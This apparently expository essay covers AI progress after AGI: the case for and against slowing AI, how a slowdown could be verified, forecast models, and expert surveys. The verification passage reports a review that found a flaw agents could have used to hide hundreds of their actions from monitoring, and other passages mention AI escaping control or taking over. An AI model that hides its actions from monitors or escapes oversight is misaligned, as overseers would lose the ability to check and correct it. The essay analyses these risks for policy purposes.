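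The case for acting before anyone knows the answer rests on timing. In one of the review's scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes a matter of weeks. If it took four weeks, a law that needed a year to pass would arrive after 13 years' worth of progress. Chan and colleagues fear that by then AI could have outpaced society's ability to adapt, escaped human control or given a few people or states unchecked power. They want governments to prepare several measures in advance:

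- **Visibility.** Auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would have to report how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving, how they divide their research spending and whether AI makes high-stakes research decisions.
- **A speed limit.** Governments would cap how fast capabilities may grow, and set safety requirements that developers must meet before continuing.
- **Shutdown options.** Someone would monitor high-stakes experiments in AI research and be able to stop them. Such research would take place in secure environments, such as networks with no outside connection.
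- **International agreements.** Countries would share information about incidents and, if necessary, slow down together so that none had to fear falling behind. They would develop the tools for checking compliance before they needed them.

Visibility is the easiest of these to justify, since it slows research very little and the others depend on it. A speed limit also needs a measure of capability that companies can't easily game. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed limits on how far future systems can exceed human abilities, which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work. It would judge progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model more capable without improving its predictions, so perplexity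 alone would miss much of the progress that matters. OpenAI also proposes other tests, and has not specified the threshold.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Outside the field, the Team Human campaign is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, and local opposition to data centers could also slow it somewhat without one.

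### The case against slowing

Slowing AI would delay its benefits. Chan and colleagues themselves think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years, and people who die during a slowdown would never receive them. Defenders of a slowdown can reply that the cures would still come later, whereas a permanent loss of control could not be undone. Researchers could also keep using existing systems for medical research. The strength of this reply depends on how great the danger is and on what people do with the extra time. OpenAI found and fixed flaws during its September pause, but a pause in which nobody made AI safer would only postpone the benefits.

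Rivals might also continue. CGTN (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" and stressed winning the AI race. Companies face the same pressure from one another and from investors. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, a valuation that would be harder to justify if the company fell behind.

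A company that pauses alone can delay progress at the frontier by about as long as its lead over the next company. If it is three months ahead and stops for a year, a rival reaches the same point after three months. Rivals that had been copying the leader's ideas might take longer, but they might also hire its impatient researchers. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, but Siddiqui notes that agreement may be difficult. Shared rules would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping, but only among those who follow them, and all six signatories of the White House accord are American.

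The remaining problem is verifying a slowdown. The largest data centers are hard to hide, and a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so inspectors could estimate how much computing power a country has. Finding out how people use it is much harder. The same chips can serve customers one hour and run automated researchers the next, and a better algorithm may fit on a memory stick. Even a company's own monitoring can fail. BNN Bloomberg reports that in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

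Chan and colleagues answer that governments should develop verification tools now, before they need an agreement. The METR and Redwood review gives this some support, since outsiders with access found what OpenAI had missed. It is weaker evidence for agreements between rival governments, which would probably give foreign inspectors less access than OpenAI gave its reviewers. An agreement to limit total computing power therefore looks easier to enforce than one to limit research automation.

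### How a slowdown changes the forecast

A pause of a few weeks would mainly change when superintelligence arrives. If all AI development stopped for a month and then resumed where it had left off, superintelligence would arrive a month later, whether progress was steady or accelerating. In practice the delay would be shorter, because chip factories would keep running and researchers would return to more computing power.

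An enforced limit on research automation could close off one route, an explosion sustained by recursive self-improvement. In the simple growth model, such an explosion continues only while AI's share of the research multiplied by r stays above 1. If r is 1.5 and a law reserved half the research for people, the product would fall from 1.5 under full automation to 0.75. Such a law would not yet constrain Anthropic, where AI did about a quarter of the research in August with only high-level supervision.

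AI could still surpass large organizations through more chips, new methods and larger collectives. At the recent rate, effective compute would grow 100,000-fold in five years even without an intelligence explosion. The limit could also be ineffective. If it covered only software, automating 5% of chip research, with an r of 5, would supply the missing 0.25. Companies might also comply only nominally, by having a person approve each decision the AI had already made.

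To put these possibilities into a forecast, one can estimate the chance of each kind of slowdown and the chance of superintelligence if it happens. Suppose a purely technical forecast gives a 60% chance by some date. The figures below are invented to show the method:

| What people do | Chance of this | Chance of superintelligence by the date | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, or only short pauses | 65% | 60% | 39% |
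| Enforce a speed limit | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Enforce a limit on research automation | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Stop all training above a threshold | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

The total is 50%, ten percentage points below the technical forecast. If one of the three enforced slowdowns were certain to happen, with their relative likelihoods the same as in the table, the total would still be about 31%.

The chances in the second column should change with the technical forecast. More capable systems can cause more serious incidents, and incidents have prompted the pauses so far, so evidence of faster progress is also reason to expect more attempts to slow it. But faster progress leaves less time for those attempts to succeed. A forecaster should raise the estimated chance of a slowdown after a serious incident, and raise it much more if governments gain the power to stop a training run or if competing companies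 stop together. Longer gaps between public releases are weaker evidence, unless auditors can confirm that research inside the companies has slowed too.

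## Combining the estimates into a forecast

Simply multiplying or adding the separate estimates would not give the chance that AI surpasses large organizations of experts, because several routes lead to that result and some obstacles would block more than one route.

### Routes and the blockers they share

The routes form a tree, shown here with what each one needs:

- AI surpasses large organizations of experts
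  - because each system becomes much more capable
    - through more computing power (needs chips and reliable checks)
    - through new methods (needs reliable checks and unpredictable breakthroughs)
    - through recursive self-improvement (needs chips, reliable checks and permission to automate research)
  - because many human-level systems work together
    - in an AI collective (needs chips and reliable checks)

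A reliable check is a way to tell good work from bad soon enough to learn from it. Every route needs such checks, at least for the parts of an organization's work that take years to prove right or wrong. A chip shortage would block three routes directly and slow the search for new methods.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three routes each have a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. If instead all three succeed when there are enough chips and all three fail when there aren't, and the chance of enough chips is 30%, then the chance that at least one succeeds is also 30%, the same as for a single route.

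The three routes are probably partly dependent, because they share blockers such as a shortage of chips. If there is a 50% chance of enough chips, and each route then has an independent 60% chance of working, each has a 30% chance overall. The chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or 47%. It is therefore best to estimate the chance of shared blockers first, and then the chance that each route works without them.

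The tree is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts a route as a success only if that route is enough by itself. Somewhat better systems in somewhat larger collectives could pass the bar even if neither improvement would be enough alone.

### A worked example

The example below uses invented percentages throughout. It gives separate chances that AI will surpass large organizations within one year of AGI, within ten years, and at any point. It starts with how AI progresses after AGI, because that affects every route.

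| Progress after AGI | Chance of this | Surpasses within one year | Within ten years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | 30% | 40% | 90% | 98% |
| Climbs steadily | 50% | 2% | 60% | 90% |
| Levels off | 20% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Total | 100% | 13% | 59% | 84% |

Each total is a weighted average. For ten years, it is 0.3 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 59%.

The earlier estimates help to choose the inputs:

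- **Accelerates.** The 30% falls within Forethought's range of 10–40% for a large software explosion. Even then, success within a year is far from certain, because training rounds of about three months leave time for only four generations.
- **Climbs steadily.** Ten years at the recent rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. AI could still fall short in fields where nobody can check its work quickly, or where teams of agents waste most of their effort.
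- **Levels off.** The cost of running a fixed system would still fall about a million-fold in ten years, so very large collectives might pass the bar anyway.

These totals assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. An enforced slowdown would reduce the three totals to 3%, 31% and 75%. If the chance of such a slowdown is 35%, the final forecast is about 10% within one year, 49% within ten years and 81% ever. The possibility of a slowdown hardly changes the last figure, because most slowdowns would delay AI without stopping it for good.

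The ten-year forecast depends more on whether progress would level off than on whether it would accelerate. If the chance of acceleration falls from 30% to 10% and the chance of a steady climb rises by the same 20 percentage points, the ten-year total in the table drops from 59% to 53%, and the one-year total drops from 13% to 5%. If 20 points move from a steady climb to leveling off instead, the ten-year total drops from 59% to 49%, and the one-year total barely changes.

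Predicting a calendar date also requires a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it arrives at the end of 2028, a 40% chance at the end of 2035, and a 20% chance after 2038. If AI has a 49% chance of surpassing large organizations within ten years of AGI and a 20% chance within three, the chance that it does so by the end of 2038 is 0.4 × 49% + 0.4 × 20%, or about 28%.

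### The AI Futures Project: acceleration continues

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) has one of the shortest timelines of any published forecast. It assumes that AI has already begun to speed up its own development and will keep doing so. It forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The paper also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Outperforming large groups of experts is a higher bar, but a company that could run millions of such systems might soon pass it.

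Their main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR investigated for 11 weeks, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues use the same figure.

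That is far more than the 10–30% speed-up that would fit the AI companies' own reports. The choice of index may explain part of the difference, because most of its tests have clear goals and checkable results, and AI has improved fastest at that kind of work.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
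| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each point on a capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The closeness of the dates is weaker support than it seems, because most of the methods start from METR's estimate or from what AI companies report about themselves, so one error could affect several of them. The February date also comes from runs that the group had recently considered very unlikely. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. A model that predicted the evidence so poorly may be wrong in other ways too.

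The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario. They later revised this to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. Less than three months later, the group calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Revisions this large suggest that the next one could also be large, in either direction.

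Other forecasters shortened their timelines in the same month. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many skeptics. He describes the revisions he covers as reactions to METR's report, so they show how persuasive forecasters found it but add little independent evidence.

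### Ord: missing abilities

Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one credible. His median date for transformative AI is 2038. By this he means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that at least doubles the pace of science and technology. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. He gave this forecast in July 2026, before METR's report and the mathematical results of that autumn.

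The forecast depends mainly on how many abilities AI still lacks. AI systems keep going from poor to near-perfect scores on benchmarks, but nobody knows whether they lack one more layer of ability or ten. Recent gains have been largest on tasks where a program can check the answer, but an AI system can't learn to run a café by failing at it 100,000 times. AI research also involves choosing experiments and inventing new architectures, and Ord thought current systems had not yet shown that they could do these things.

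Ord adds a delay that most forecasts leave out, which is the time AI would need to gain experience. A newly trained superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but still couldn't run Apple. Some experience comes only with time, such as living through a business cycle. Ord guesses that reaching senior-level performance could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. Copies could pool their experience, but they couldn't experience events that haven't happened yet. If he is right, AI could surpass research fields in mathematics years before it surpassed large companies, and it must surpass both to meet the bar.

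### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan: slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give no date for superintelligence. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how quickly people and organizations change than by AI's capabilities. They place their view on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and one for how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its effects. They associate many AI executives with the quadrant where people take only the potential seriously.

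This develops Narayanan and Kapoor's position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but neither of which is like a separate species. The newer essay emphasizes AI's potential more, and lists the prospects for recursive self-improvement among the topics that need better evidence.

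Most of this is compatible with a short forecast for AI's abilities. A system could outperform every drug company at designing medicines while hospitals and regulators took ten years to adopt them. The two views conflict only if AI needs those institutions in order to improve. For example, it might be able to learn to run hospitals only by working in them. Slow adoption would then also delay AI from surpassing organizations in virtually every domain.

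### Google DeepMind: no date

Genewein and colleagues think a single forecast of AI progress may be of little use for decisions. When growth is exponential or faster, small errors in the growth rate lead to enormous errors in the forecast. If effective compute grew eightfold a year instead of tenfold, it would be about a ninth as large after ten years. They recommend keeping several different models, combining their results, and revising them often as indicators like algorithmic efficiency change. This is good advice if the models don't all use the same data. They also expect forecasting AI progress to become a substantial research field.

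### What researchers expect

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers from that group in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

The main split was between company and university researchers. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven saw computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas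 to be harder to automate.

The interviews suggest several reasons for the split. Company researchers had seen progress firsthand and watched earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Believers are also more likely to join AI companies, which need to impress investors. So neither group should be treated as neutral, and the number of people on each side should not be read as a probability. Field and colleagues also did not choose the participants at random, and the interviews took place before the results of 2026.

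The participants also named evidence that would change their minds. One suggested AI completing 40-hour tasks, and another suggested AI proposing a new training method and showing that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. AI is getting closer to the first, since by 2026 the best models could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time.

A larger but older survey, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2022, asked 738 machine learning researchers about progress after human-level AI. It defined human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher standard than matching the median person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide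 to what researchers think now, but it does show that many of them distinguished between AI eventually becoming vastly better than people and doing so soon after reaching human level.

### Common errors

Ord lists 14 mistakes that people make in forecasting AI. Four of them can change a forecast by years.

The AI Futures Project's 2027 is a date for automating AI research, while Ord's 2038 is for AI that could take over the world. Part of the eleven-year gap is therefore the time between those milestones.

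A forecast can't extend the recent growth of training runs indefinitely, because they are growing faster than the supply of chips. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year and the supply of chips about 2.5-fold, so the share of chips that the largest run needs doubles each year. If the largest run needed 5% of the world's AI chips today, it would need all of them in a little over four years. After that, training runs could grow no faster than the supply.

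Showing that each step towards superintelligence is plausible doesn't show that all of them are likely to happen. If a forecast depends on five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five is only 33%. It is also easy to forget the conditions an estimate depends on. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 35–65% assumes no substantial slowdown. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent superintelligence before 2028, the range falls to 28–52%.

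A forecast that drops the error bars on these estimates hides how uncertain they are. METR's 95% range for Anthropic's acceleration factor is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, 凤凰网 reports. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the wider range implies that AI could be speeding up progress by 8% to 150%. METR also removed its evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute from the public version of its report, so outsiders can't check that step.

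Ord also warns against assuming that the current benchmark is the last one that matters, that all abilities will arrive together, or that AI research is just programming. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a related problem. It used to forecast automated coding by extending the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but in August it said that nobody knows what length would be enough, or whether any would be.

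Another mistake is to treat uncertainty as a reason to carry on as usual. Ord compares AI to a volcano near a town, which some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, and should start building barriers in case the second is.

### Which observations should change the forecast

An observation is useful if one kind of future makes it much more likely than another does.

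| Observation | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency improves much faster than threefold a year, while staff and computing power grow as usual | Acceleration |
| Successive models bring larger and larger improvements, including in work that nobody can check automatically | Acceleration |
| AI does more and more of the research, but efficiency still improves about threefold a year | A steady climb |
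| Effective compute keeps growing, but several new models in a row bring smaller and smaller improvements | Leveling off |
| Mathematics and programming improve, but experts see no improvement in research proposals or business decisions | Leveling off below the bar |
| Companies release fewer models while using more chips internally | Unclear, because progress may be continuing out of sight |

Such evidence would change the forecast in the worked example. Suppose algorithmic efficiency improved ninefold in a year, twice as many doublings as usual, without unusual growth in staff or computing power. Someone might give this a 60% chance if progress is going to accelerate, 15% if it will climb steadily and 5% if it will level off. Multiplying these figures by the three scenarios' starting chances of 30%, 50% and 20% gives 18%, 7.5% and 1%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 68% for acceleration,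 28% for a steady climb and 4% for leveling off. Before allowing for a slowdown, the chance of surpassing large organizations within a year of AGI would rise from 13% to 28%, and the chance within ten years from 59% to about 78%.

### How long one has to watch

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how long an observer would need to tell accelerating growth from steady exponential growth:

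1. Improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies AI's capability by the same factor.
2. If growth is steady, the average wait between improvements stays the same. If it is accelerating, each average wait is a fixed percentage shorter than the last.
3. The observer records a certain number of waits and then decides once, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

For the accelerating case, Li and colleagues use returns to research of about 1.4 and a starting pace of roughly one doubling every four and a half months. The answer depends heavily on the size of the improvements:

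| Each improvement adds | Improvements needed | Average wait for a verdict | Average time left | 90% range for time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1–0.6 months |

The time left runs until the equations reach infinity, not until superintelligence arrives. Li and colleagues stress that these are illustrations and not forecasts.

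Observers can reach a conclusion sooner when improvements are small, because they have more data. Most gains in algorithmic efficiency seem to come from many small changes, which should help observers inside AI companies. People outside mostly see a new model every few months, so their situation is closer to the lower rows of the table.

The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the observer knows in advance the normal rate of improvement and how strong the acceleration would be, and sees every improvement as it happens. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the normal rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. With 1% improvements, that would be about 200 instead of 130.

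Public benchmarks would take even longer to reveal an acceleration. Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is rising at 14 points a year, and that rate starts growing by 50% a year. After one year, the score would be about 3 points above the steady trend. The uncertainty in a single model's score can be that large, so the difference could easily be noise. After two years, the score would be about 15 points above the trend, which would be hard to miss. An observer who relied on the index alone would therefore need between one and two years to detect even this fairly strong acceleration.

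Checking more often doesn't solve the problem, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. If twelve monthly checks were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year of steady growth would be 46%. Someone who checks every month needs stronger evidence at each check, which delays the conclusion.

The date would be uncertain even if the growth rate were known exactly. If each improvement doubles AI's capability, Li and colleagues' 90% range for when the equations reach infinity is about 10 to 32 months. Uncertainty about the returns to research widens this range. Using a published range for these returns, Li and colleagues calculate a 74% chance that the returns are above 1, the threshold for acceleration. If they are, there is still a 15% chance that the equations take more than five years to reach infinity, because acceleration builds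 up very slowly when returns are only just above the threshold.

When each improvement doubles capability, a government that needs twelve months to respond has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if it starts while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. At the starting pace of 4.5 months per doubling, it would have a 14% chance of not being ready in time.
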